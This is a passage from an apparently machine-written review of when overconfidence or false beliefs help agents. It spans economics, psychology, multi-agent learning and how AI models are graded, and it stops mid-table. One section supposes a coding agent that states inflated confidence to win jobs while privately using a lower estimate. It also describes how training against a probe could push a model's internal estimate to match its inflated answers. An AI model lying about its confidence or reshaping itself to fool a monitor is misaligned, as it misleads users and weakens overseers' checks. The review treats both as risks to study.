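He and Libgober describe such an error in the same duopoly. Each extra unit really lowers the price by 1, but company 1 is sure that it lowers the price by only 0.5. It works out the rest of the demand curve from the prices it observes, and settles on

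price = 0.625 − 0.5(q₁ + q₂)

Given this belief and a rival that makes 1/4, company 1's best output is 1/2. It correctly predicts a price of 0.625 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.25, so checking its price forecasts would reveal no error. It is wrong only about what would happen if it made less. It thinks that cutting its output to 3/8 would reduce its profit from 0.125 to 0.117, but the cut would actually raise its profit to 0.141 if the rival stayed at 1/4. The company therefore sees no reason to cut back, and it keeps its advantage.

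This works only if the company rules out the true slope. If it considered several slopes, including the true one, it could learn from the data which was right and would then do no better than its accurate rival.

He and Libgober (2020), in *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications*, an earlier version of the same work, show that an error can help an agent that keeps learning from data but harm a dogmatic one. In their example, demand changes from day to day, and each company gets its own imperfect forecast of it. One company overestimates how similar its rival's forecast is to its own. When it forecasts high demand, it expects the rival to produce a lot and push the price down. The rival produces less than expected, so the price stays higher. The company wrongly concludes that extra output hardly affects the price, so it produces more. Rivals that recognise the company produce less in response,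 and it earns more than accurate companies do if its bias is small.

The same bias hurts a company that already knows how output affects the price. The company learns nothing from the surprisingly high prices, so it doesn't become bolder. The bias just makes it more cautious on good days, because it expects its rival to be producing a lot too.

The value of a bias also depends on which opponents the agent meets. When biased companies meet only each other, they do better if they underestimate how similar their forecasts are, because both then produce less, which keeps the price up. When nobody responds to an agent's choices, He and Libgober find that accurate agents generally do at least as well as biased ones in the long run. So a developer who wanted to give an agent a useful false belief would need to know who its opponents will be and what it will learn.

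Sellers can also come to hold profitable false beliefs by accident. In the model in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two companies estimate demand from their own sales. If their prices happen to rise together, each infers that the other follows its price, and so that it will lose few customers by charging more. Both then raise their prices, which strengthens the pattern and leads to further increases until they reach the price a monopoly would charge. Once prices stop rising, the apparent link between the two companies' prices weakens, and prices eventually fall back. Neither company has to know what the other believes, and while prices are high, both gain at their customers' expense.

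### Convincing others by convincing oneself

Competitors may give way to a confident agent to avoid a clash, while employers and customers may respond to it because they take confidence as a sign of ability. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more effectively. Someone who believes her own claims has no private doubts that her face or voice might reveal.

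Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether the prospect of persuading others makes people overconfident. In Munich, 288 people took a short intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 later by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, under a payment rule that made an honest estimate the best policy. Those who expected to persuade others gave an average of 62.0%, against 57.8% for the rest. Exactly half the participants were in the top two, so people in both conditions were overconfident on average.

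The 4.2-point difference was barely statistically significant, and excluding one person who estimated 5% removes the significance. A follow-up experiment with 400 people produced stronger evidence, with averages of 60.8% and 54.4%.

The researchers also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. They showed each of the 144 persuaders a coloured ball that indicated whether they had been in the top two, but the colour had a one in four chance of being wrong. People who had done equally well therefore ended up with different levels of confidence by chance. Each persuader then met four "employers" and told each one, in a single sentence, how likely they were to be in the top two. The employers earned money for judging this correctly. In the main sessions, each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points. Roughly half of the effect came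 from the number people stated, and the rest from their manner.

These results suggest that self-deception brings a small benefit. If the prospect of persuading others adds 4 to 6 points to a person's confidence, it should add only 1 or 2 points to an employer's estimate of that person, which could still decide a close competition. But each employer's four estimates had to add up to 200%, so an employer could raise one person's estimate only by lowering someone else's.

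The second test also didn't compare biased people with accurate ones, because someone who becomes more confident after seeing a misleading ball has reasoned correctly from bad evidence. The result shows that sincere confidence persuades people, whether or not it comes from self-deception.

In a third of the sessions, the employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. Trivers's argument implies that sincere confidence should matter more when the audience is better at detecting lies. In these sessions, confidence had no detectable effect, and the employers were better at picking out the people who had really done well. But very few of the people they judged happened to have received misleading feedback, so the researchers could hardly separate confidence from ability and draw no firm conclusion.

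Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found the same two effects in another experiment, and one way the bias arises. When people who expected to persuade others could look for information about how they had done, they searched in a way that brought them more flattering feedback. This raised their confidence, which in turn made them more persuasive.

### When the audience finds out

These experiments ended before anyone could hold a false claim against the person who made it. *The Cocksure Conundrum* (Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel, 2022) reviews the effects of overconfidence over longer periods. Overconfident people tend to gain status among their peers, in both new and longer-lasting groups. But peers who discover the exaggeration may see them as arrogant, incompetent or poor partners.

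An explicit claim of confidence is easy to check and can damage a person's standing once it proves false, but people who convey confidence through tone of voice, eye contact and posture seem to keep their status even after others learn they were overconfident. Some experiments have found little or no penalty for overconfidence of any kind, but Ronay and colleagues note that these mostly involved one-off meetings between people in Western countries, who had little reason to worry about their reputations.

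Ronay and colleagues also describe an experiment with golden-crowned sparrows, which have coloured patches that indicate their rank. When researchers painted larger patches on low-ranking birds, those birds won more confrontations with strangers from neighbouring flocks, but not with members of their own flock, who already knew them.

Ronay and colleagues argue that people once lived mostly among others who knew them well, and that modern life has weakened this check on overconfidence. Someone with a reputation for exaggerating can now change jobs or move to another city. This is a plausible explanation of why overconfidence might benefit people more today, but they support it mainly by comparing cultures, which differ in many other ways.

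Whether exaggeration helps an agent depends on how often others discover it and what happens when they do. If an agent earns an extra $1 per customer by exaggerating and loses $10 each time it is discovered, exaggerating is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 10% per customer.

### Could an AI agent commit itself without a false belief?

An AI agent's competitors usually can't observe its beliefs, because its stated confidence may be misleading and few developers would let a competitor examine the network. But competitors only need to predict what the agent will do, and in some ways this should be easier with software than with people. A company that expects to negotiate with a widely available model can practise on copies of it thousands of times and learn whether it ever backs down.

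The prediction may still fail, because the other company can change its agent's instructions or replace the model overnight without telling anyone. A person can't change character so easily. So an AI agent that is stubborn only because of a false belief has a weak commitment unless others can check which model and instructions it is running.

If others can check how an agent decides, the agent doesn't need a false belief to influence them. Heller and Winter show that a weaker version of their equilibrium is equivalent to one in which owners with accurate beliefs choose the biases of the agents who act for them. A company deploying an AI agent is like one of these owners. It could make its agent believe that the rival will produce nothing, which would lead the agent to produce 1/2. But the rival cuts back because it expects that output, whatever the reason for it. The company could therefore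 earn the same profit of 1/8 by publishing a decision rule that tells an agent with accurate beliefs to produce 1/2.

A contract could do this too. Suppose company 1 promises its customers an output of 1/2 and agrees to pay them a penalty if it makes less. When the rival makes q, company 1 could gain at most q²/4 by breaking its promise. The rival never has a reason to make more than 1/2, so if the penalty is above 1/16, company 1 will keep its promise and never have to pay.

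He and Libgober's most profitable false belief would also be accurate if the company had publicly committed to its output. Under this belief, which they call an "illusion of control", the company thinks that the price depends only on its own output, and that producing q will bring a price of (1 − q)/2. That is false if the rival chooses its output without knowing q, but once the company has publicly committed to q, the rival's best response does bring the price to (1 − q)/2. A company with accurate beliefs would then do the same calculation and also produce 1/2.

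A published rule can be more flexible than a false belief. It can require the agent to estimate demand in each new market and adjust its output, which gives it the main advantage of He and Libgober's biased learners. It can also include an exception for a rival that has already committed to producing 1/2. The agent would then produce 1/4 and earn 1/16, whereas it would earn nothing if both companies produced 1/2. An agent convinced that its rival will produce nothing can't use such an exception, because it will never think the exception applies.

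A false belief would have an advantage over a rule or a contract only if competitors could verify it more easily. This may often be true of people, since others can judge a person's character over many years but can't inspect a private resolution. It is hard to think of a case where it would be true of software. But removing the false belief doesn't protect anyone else. Two shops with accurate agents and a published promise to match each other's prices could keep prices as high as the two shops with wishful agents.

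### Stating confidence without holding it

Trivers's argument is weaker still for an AI agent that communicates in text, because it has no face or voice to give it away. Sarfati and colleagues used a probe to recover better estimates from a model's internal activity than the model's stated ones. An agent could therefore impress an audience with a high number and use a better estimate for its own decisions. Suppose a coding agent wins a job by claiming a 90% chance of success when its own estimate is 60%. It can still use the 60% to decide to test its work before delivering it. An agent that really believed the 90% might skip the tests.

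This agent would be lying to the person who hired it, whereas an overconfident agent that reports what it believes is sincere but mistaken. Both mislead the user equally about the odds, but the lie does more damage to trust. A user can learn to discount the estimates of an agent that is always too optimistic. If an agent states whatever number wins the job, its estimates may change with the audience, and the user has reason to doubt its other claims, such as whether it ran the tests.

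A lie may nevertheless be easier for developers to fix than sincere overconfidence. If the agent contains an accurate estimate, developers may be able to recover it with a probe, or train the agent to report it by scoring its reports with a proper scoring rule. A sincerely overconfident agent has no better estimate to recover, so developers have to improve its judgment of its own abilities.

Developers could also recreate the conditions that Trivers described. Suppose they penalise a model whenever a probe finds a gap between its internal estimate and its stated confidence, but keep rewarding it for answers that win people over. The model could satisfy both demands if its internal estimate became as overconfident as its answers. The probe would then find no gap, but the model's own decisions would get worse. To avoid this, developers would have to stop rewarding the model for sounding sure,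 as well as checking that its stated confidence matches its internal estimate.

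## The case that optimism helps an agent explore, learn and persist

An agent that learns from experience uses its current estimates to choose what to try, and it learns only about what it tries. Suppose the agent knows that one slot machine pays out half the time. A second machine pays out 60% of the time, but the agent tries it twice and loses both times, which will happen in 16% of cases. If the agent always plays the machine that looks better, it will never return to the second machine and never learn that it pays more. Two wins would also have misled the agent, but it would have kept playing the second machine and soon learned the true rate.

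An agent therefore tends to correct its overestimates but keep its underestimates. If confidence can change an agent's evidence or its chance of success, a false belief might help the agent even when it has no rivals. The case for strict calibration assumes that confidence has neither effect.

### Exploring without a false belief

Programmers have a standard remedy called optimism in the face of uncertainty, in which the agent picks the option with the highest plausible value instead of the highest estimated value. Suppose it has won 60 of 100 plays on one slot machine and 5 of 10 on another, so its estimates are 60% and 50%. If it counts any rate within two standard errors of an estimate as plausible, the first machine could pay out up to 70% of the time and the second up to 82%, so it plays the second. If that machine keeps paying out half the time, its highest plausible rate falls below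 the first machine's after about 26 plays in total, and the agent goes back to the first.

This agent is optimistic only in its rule for choosing. It believes nothing false, and its estimate for the second machine stays at 50%. An agent that plays slot machines alone can therefore explore well and stay calibrated. Exploring well is harder when the payoff depends on a partner who is also learning.

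### A game that defeats careful averaging

In a test known as the climbing game, two agents each pick A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the same payoff. Neither sees what the other picked. The table shows the payoffs, along with the average and the best result of each of the first agent's actions:

| First agent picks | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C | Average | Best |
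|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 11 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |

The agents would do best if both picked A. But at the start of training they act more or less at random, and an agent that averages its results will rate C highest. Its partner will prefer C for the same reason. Once the partner settles on C, the first agent does better with B, which brings 6 instead of 5. The partner then does better with B too, which brings 7. They stay there because either agent would lose by changing alone.

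The averaging agent is right about its current partner, since A loses 6.3 on average against someone who acts at random. A becomes the best choice only if the partner picks it at least 61% of the time (and otherwise picks B and C equally often). The partner has no reason to do that while the first agent avoids A, and more data would not help. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) reports that in most games of this kind, the expected learning step at the start of training leads away from the best outcome.

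An agent that remembers only the best result of each action would pick A. So would its partner, whose best results are 11, 7 and 6. Each would overrate A while the other was still experimenting, but once that error led both to choose A, they would get 11 every time.

### Forgetting the bad results

Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes three methods that use this idea. All of them modify Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate Q of what each action is worth. In a game with a single move, ordinary Q-learning shifts the estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new result r. Hysteretic Q-learning uses two fractions:

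Q ← Q + α(r − Q) if r is above Q

Q ← Q + β(r − Q) if r is below Q, where β is smaller than α

When β equals α, this is ordinary Q-learning. When β is zero and α is 1, it becomes distributed Q-learning, which keeps the best result so far and ignores everything worse. The next table shows roughly where the estimates settle in the climbing game if the partner acts at random and the agent learns in small steps:

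| β as a share of α | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | Action that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 | C |
| 0.5 | −1.6 | −0.8 | 2.5 | C |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 | A |
| 0 (distributed) | 11 | 7 | 5 | A |

Here the agent prefers A only if it is so optimistic that a bad surprise counts for less than a fifth as much as a good one.

Distributed Q-learning finds the best joint plan in the long run if the agents can see the whole situation and nothing happens by chance. Two plans may be equally good, and the agents could each follow a different one, so each agent must also remember which action first brought its best result.

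The method can fail when rewards are random. Suppose that when both agents pick B, they get 14 or 0 on the toss of a coin instead of a sure 7. Distributed learners now remember 14 for B and 11 for A, so both pick B and average 7. Hysteretic learners give some weight to bad results, but if β is a tenth of α and the partner has settled on B, the estimate for B still climbs to about 12.7, above the 11 for A. Optimistic learners make this mistake because they attribute bad results to their partner even when the cause was chance. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2023) explains that such agents cannot always tell whether a reward varied by chance or because the partner was exploring.

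Lenient Q-learning tries to avoid this by making the optimism temporary. The agent ignores a bad result with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant and T is a "temperature" that falls each time the agent takes the action. It ignores 95% of bad results when KT is 3, and about 10% when KT has fallen to 0.1. The agent eventually averages its results like an ordinary learner, but by then its partner has mostly stopped experimenting.

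In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Palmer and Bloembergen compared these methods on a simulated task in which two agents have to carry goods together. Hysteretic agents did well when rewards were predictable, but lenient agents were more likely to find the best plan when rewards were random. Nguyen and colleagues later found that agents modelled on human memory, some of which also used leniency or two learning rates, learned faster and coordinated better on a similar task.

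### Optimistic learning with honest estimates

The agents in these methods have inflated estimates, but newer work suggests that the inflation isn't necessary. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2024) modifies a type of learning that directly adjusts the probability of each action. Normally an action becomes more likely when it does better than expected and less likely when it does worse. The modified method makes only the first adjustment, and it does not deliberately raise the agent's estimate of how well it is doing.

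Over 25 rounds of the climbing game, the optimistic agents earned a reward of 11 per round, while two standard methods earned 7 and a third earned 6. In a related game, the best outcomes give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and a failed attempt at the best ones brings a penalty. With penalties from 25 to 100, the optimistic agents got 10 and the standard methods all got 2. With no penalty, every method got 10. Across 19 harder tasks, including simulated robots with a separate agent for each group of joints, the optimistic method beat strong competitors on 13 and matched them on the rest.

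Zhao and colleagues also ran deep hysteretic learners on a two-player cooking game. The most optimistic of these had the highest value estimates and the worst scores. In the report's terms, a behavioural bias helped but a cognitive bias did harm. However, the agents with the behavioural bias learned slowly at first on the robot tasks because they discarded the information in bad results, and random rewards can still mislead them.

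Optimism in the face of uncertainty doesn't reliably solve the same problem. Two general exploration methods that Zhao and colleagues tried also got stuck at 7 per round. Such methods favour unfamiliar options, and after a few results of −30, A is familiar and looks terrible. A method that seeks out rarely visited situations did succeed on a small box-pushing task with a similar trap, but it becomes impractical as tasks get larger.

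Optimism can also be a taste for risk. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have each agent value an action at

(1/λ) × log(average of e^(λr))

where a higher λ gives more weight to good results. With λ = 0.1 and a random partner, A is worth 3.0 in the climbing game, B 2.6 and C 2.0, so the agent picks A while knowing exactly how its partner behaves. Zhang and colleagues prove that the formula gives the same value as imagining that the agents act better than they do, minus a penalty for straying too far from the facts. The same choices can therefore come from a rosy belief or from accurate beliefs and a liking for gambles.

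In their experiment on a small grid, ordinary learners mostly stayed at a safe, inferior spot, while the optimistic ones moved to the best one. The gains were slight on a harder task, in which two agents control a table to balance a ball on it. The best optimistic setting scored 169.2, against 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for ordinary learning. Scores varied by a few points from run to run.

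Agents that can communicate may need no optimism. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), each agent is a program that its partner can read. In one run of the climbing game, both programs ended up with a fixed rule to play for the 11 and a request, written as a comment, that the partner do the same. Such a commitment, which the two companies could also have published, makes A the best response for an agent with accurate beliefs.

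### Learning more from good news

Psychologists have found a milder version of two-rate learning in people, monkeys and mice. In a typical experiment, the subject chooses repeatedly between two machines with unknown payout rates. Subjects seem to learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, which researchers call a positivity bias. When people also see what the other machine would have paid, they learn more from its bad surprises than from its good ones. They therefore show a confirmation bias, learning most from whatever suggests they chose well.

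Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, tested whether a positivity bias, or learning more from good news than from bad, helps simulated learners by letting them evolve. In each generation of 1,000 agents, the worst 5% left no descendants and the best 5% left two each. After 200 generations, the bias had evolved in every run of every environment with fixed payout rates except the richest, where the machines paid out 45% and 95% of the time. In that environment, 64% of the runs produced agents that learned more from bad news.

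The long-run estimates help to explain this. If a machine pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing, a learner with rates α₊ for good surprises and α₋ for bad ones settles around

Q = α₊p / (α₊p + α₋(1 − p))

Suppose an agent gives good surprises three times as much weight as bad ones when it learns. It will come to estimate that slot machines with payout rates of 10% and 30% pay out 25% and 56% of the time. Both estimates are too high, but the gap between them grows from 20 points to 31, so an agent that chooses somewhat randomly will pick the better machine more often. If the true rates are 70% and 90%, the estimates become 88% and 96%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 9 because high estimates have little room to rise.

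*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, 2024) extended such simulations to groups of up to 20 agents that could see each other's choices and rewards. Groups with a confirmation bias usually earned more than unbiased ones. The main exceptions were small groups in the rich environment, where the two machines paid out 70% and 90% of the time. In pairs there, a strong bias lowered the average chance of picking the better machine at the end of the simulation from 85% to 69%. Often one agent did well while the other became stuck. In groups of five, a mild bias raised the chance from 84% to 95%, because some agents kept using the other machine and supplied evidence about it. The best bias gave confirming news two to three times the weight of other news.

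The advantage may also depend on stable conditions. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* notes that confirmation bias helps less when payout rates keep changing, because past results then predict future ones less well.

### Is the bias real, and does it beat good learning?

If random choice were the only problem, an unbiased agent could fix it by choosing less randomly. Hoxha and colleagues let the amount of randomness evolve too, and the bias still spread. But each of their agents was also handicapped by learning rates that stayed fixed as it learned.

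In *Bias or Optimality*, Godara (2025) fitted the usual model, which has constant learning rates, to the choices of a Bayesian learner. The fitted model showed both a positivity bias and a confirmation bias, though the learner had neither. When a Bayesian learner starts with no idea of a machine's payout rate and has seen n results, the next one moves its estimate by 1/(n + 3) of the surprise, whether the surprise is good or bad. That is a third of the way on the first result, a tenth on the eighth and a hundredth on the ninety-eighth. The learner soon stops switching between machines, because single results hardly affect its estimates. The biases appear because a learner with constant rates can switch that rarely only if it discounts bad news about its choice.

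Godara then refitted the human choices from *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*. The biased model fit them more closely but has more adjustable parameters, and after a standard penalty for these, the Bayesian model described most people best. This result depends on how heavily one penalises complexity, so Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian. As a better test, Godara suggests training people separately on a new machine whose payout rate lies between the two models' final estimates for the original machine, then seeing which machine they prefer.

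The same point weakens the evidence from simulations in which bias helps. They compare biased agents with unbiased ones that never learn to discount a single result. These unbiased agents are weak opponents, like the one in Johnson and Fowler's contest. The simulations show that a bias can compensate for a crude learning rule, but a programmer can usually replace the rule instead.

An agent can also benefit from seeking evidence that confirms its beliefs while still interpreting that evidence correctly. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (2026) models an agent that can choose its sources of evidence based on what it already believes. If it favors confirming sources by the right amount, its chance of error is exponentially lower than that of an agent with a single unbiased source, because it asks more informative questions.

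The case for biased updating is stronger when every theory the agent considers is wrong. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent is sure that it lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. If the agent strictly follows Bayes's rule, it will swing between near-certainty in each theory. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) proves that an agent that underreacts to evidence in a certain way learns as if it were also considering mixtures of its theories, which in this example include the truth. Such an agent can end up better calibrated than one that follows Bayes's rule.

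### How language models take good and bad news

Language models can learn within a single conversation from results in the prompt. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, choose between slot machines in imaginary casinos. The fitted learning rates were 0.87 for better-than-expected results and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones, a much larger difference than in people. The model learned more from worse-than-expected results when they came from the machine it had not chosen. When the model was told that someone else had made the choice, the asymmetry disappeared.

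The researchers also trained small networks only on these tasks until they were close to the Bayesian ideal, and the networks showed the same patterns. Schubert and colleagues take this as a sign that the asymmetry is rational. Godara's result suggests that it could instead come from the fitting method, because constant learning rates fitted to a nearly Bayesian learner should show a bias even if the learner has none. This could also explain some of the asymmetry in the language model, though perhaps not a gap as large as 0.87 to 0.10.

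Later studies found that some models overreact to evidence against their beliefs, and did not find a general bias toward good news. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model that received opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as an ideal Bayesian would, while it gave supporting advice about the right weight. But seeing its own earlier answer made it more confident in that answer. Models that chose biochemistry experiments in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also overreacted to new data.

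Other models give too little weight to later evidence. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) finds that early preferences between options persist because new evidence has little influence, and *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) finds that models discount weak evidence when it contradicts stronger evidence they saw earlier. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence* (2026) reports that strong signs that a patient was getting worse moved the models' risk estimates about 20 percentage points more than equally strong signs of improvement. The direction of the error depends so much on the task that it is not a reliable way to make a model explore well.

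### When pessimism is the better policy

An agent can correct an overestimate only if it can act on it and see what happens, which an agent learning from a fixed set of records cannot do. Suppose ten treatments each work half the time, and a hospital has tried each on ten patients. On average, the treatment with the best record will have worked for about 74% of its patients, just by luck. An agent that picks the treatment with the best record will therefore expect far too much of it, and won't find out until somebody uses it.

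The remedy is the reverse of optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent picks the option whose lowest plausible value is highest. If one treatment worked for 60 of 100 patients and another for 7 of 10, the lowest plausible rates are about 50% and 41%, so the agent recommends the first, though it can still believe that the second probably works better. Some methods go further and lower the estimates themselves. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains an agent to put low values on actions that its data rarely contain. These estimates can be badly wrong as predictions and still keep the agent away from untested actions.

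Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter took pessimism further in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their idealised agent keeps a range of theories about how the world works and weighs them by Bayes's rule. It selects theories, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a set level, then chooses the plan whose worst result under those theories is best. Suppose the leading theories have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 10%, and the set level is 90%. A plan gains 10 if either of the first two is true and loses 50 if the third is. The plan's average result is positive, but the agent does nothing instead, because the first two theories total only 85% and so it must also consider the third.

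A pessimistic agent would hardly explore by itself, so Cohen and Hutter let it hand decisions to a mentor, such as a human expert. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. If it is pessimistic enough, it also has a high probability of never causing a kind of event that has not happened before. The agent cannot run on a real computer, and the proof assumes that one of its theories is true. Its pessimism requires no false beliefs, because it assigns probabilities as an ordinary Bayesian would and is cautious only in how it chooses actions.

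### Confidence that keeps people going

Confidence can also change how hard someone tries. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole consider people who give too much weight to the present. For example, a student might be deciding whether to write an essay that gives her a 30% chance of a prize worth 5. The effort is worth making if the expected gain is more than 1, and here it is 1.5. But when the time comes to start, she counts future gains at half their value, so the expected gain seems to be only 0.75 and she puts the work off. If she believed her chance was 45%, the gain would seem to be 1.13, and she would start.

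Her overconfidence makes up for her impatience, much as a doubled estimate made up for a threshold that was too high. But it misleads her when impatience plays no part, as when she signs up months ahead for a contest she has little hope of winning. A deadline would get the essay written without misleading her about the contest. Bénabou and Tirole also point out that confidence can reduce effort when talent can substitute for work, since a student who is sure of passing may not study.

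Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite make a stronger case in *Confidence-Enhanced Performance* (2004). In their model, confidence directly improves a person's chance of success, as when nervousness makes a speaker stumble. Suppose someone who believes her chance is b really has a chance of 0.4 + 0.4b. Her belief is calibrated only at 67%, where it matches her real chance. If she believes 90%, she is overconfident, but she succeeds 76% of the time. Lowering her threshold for accepting tasks couldn't replace this benefit, because the belief itself raises her chance of success. Her overconfidence still misleads her about which tasks to take on. She will accept a task that is worthwhile only with at least an 80% chance of success, though her real chance is 76%. Compte and Postlewaite find that people are nevertheless better off with some bias in how they remember their successes and failures.

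### What an AI agent that gives up early needs

The reasons people benefit from confidence may not apply to an AI agent that abandons tasks too soon. Software doesn't have to be impatient in the way a student can be. If the agent's training penalises long attempts more heavily than its user would, it will stop early even with accurate beliefs, and its developers can reduce the penalty.

Compte and Postlewaite's effect is harder to rule out. A language model's earlier text influences what it writes next, so an agent that has written that a bug is probably unfixable might search less carefully afterwards. Developers could test this by giving a model the same tasks with different statements about its odds of success. If the model solved more tasks when told its odds were better, they could then try instructing it to search thoroughly whatever the odds, which might bring the same benefit without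 distorting its estimate.

Often the agent may simply be underconfident. Suppose half of a certain class of bugs are fixable, and each attempt at a fixable one has a 30% chance of success. A fix is worth 20 and an attempt costs 1, so the agent should continue as long as its next attempt has at least a 5% chance of working. Each failure makes it more likely that the bug is unfixable. The number of attempts the agent makes before it gives up depends on how many bugs it thinks are fixable:

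| Share of bugs the agent thinks are fixable | Failed attempts before it stops | Average gain per bug |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2.0 |
| 50% (correct) | 5 | 4.4 |
| 90% | 11 | 2.7 |

The overconfident agent does better than the underconfident one here, and both do much worse than the accurate one. Encouragement would help the agent that stops after one failure, but only up to a point. It would hurt agents that already persist with failing approaches.

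## Which rewards and competitive settings push AI systems toward overconfidence

Developers decide how to score an AI system's answers, and their customers decide which of several systems gets a job. Developers rarely set a system's confidence directly, but both of these decisions can favour confidence over accuracy without anyone intending it.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 600 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 400 and about 640 if it guesses. Guessing therefore raises the expected score even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

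Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models state falsehoods as facts partly because right-or-wrong tests reward guessing. Some errors arise earlier, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it has hardly seen. They calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to admit when it doesn't know, but developers who compare versions of a model by their scores on these tests will tend to keep the ones that guess.

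Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a coding agent's patch either passes its tests or fails. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but under its guidelines "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair reply that contains invented facts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and state this penalty in the instructions. By the earlier threshold rule, a model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t.

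A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Some exams for people also penalize wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want to change existing benchmarks rather than add new tests that check for invented facts, because one test that penalizes guessing will have little influence if many others still reward it.

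The argument proves that guessing raises expected scores on such tests, but it doesn't establish how much of any particular model's guessing comes from the way its developers graded it.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. The company also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part.

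At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%, but its net score was only 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70% of those it didn't get right. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best net score, got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

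Which of the two did better depends on the penalty:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 would be the better choice for someone whose loss from a wrong answer is less than about half their gain from a right one, assuming neither model would answer differently if it knew the stakes. Newer models have since taken the lead in accuracy. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was first in mid-November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

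Guessing can now lower a model's position on a prominent leaderboard. In the October 2026 version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this test 10% of the total weight and avoiding hallucination another 5%. If the hallucination component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the model that can answer 600 of 1,000 questions without guessing would earn 11 index points by abstaining on the rest and 6.4 by guessing. This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though it covers only one of the nine tests in the index.

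A high guessing rate shows that a model is willing to answer, but not that it overestimates its chance of being right. A student who fills in every box on a multiple-choice exam may know which answers are guesses. To check for overestimation, a tester could ask for the model's confidence in each answer, or announce a large penalty for wrong answers and see whether it stops guessing.

### Training on right answers alone

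Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model tries many answers, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this reward encourages guessing and doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. A model with probability p of being right earns p on average, whether it states a confidence of 10% or 100%.

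This alone explains why training doesn't correct a model's confidence, but not why the confidence ends up too high. Part of the reason is that many models are already overconfident when this training starts.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so it often had to answer with missing evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, ranging from trivia to mathematics:

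| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
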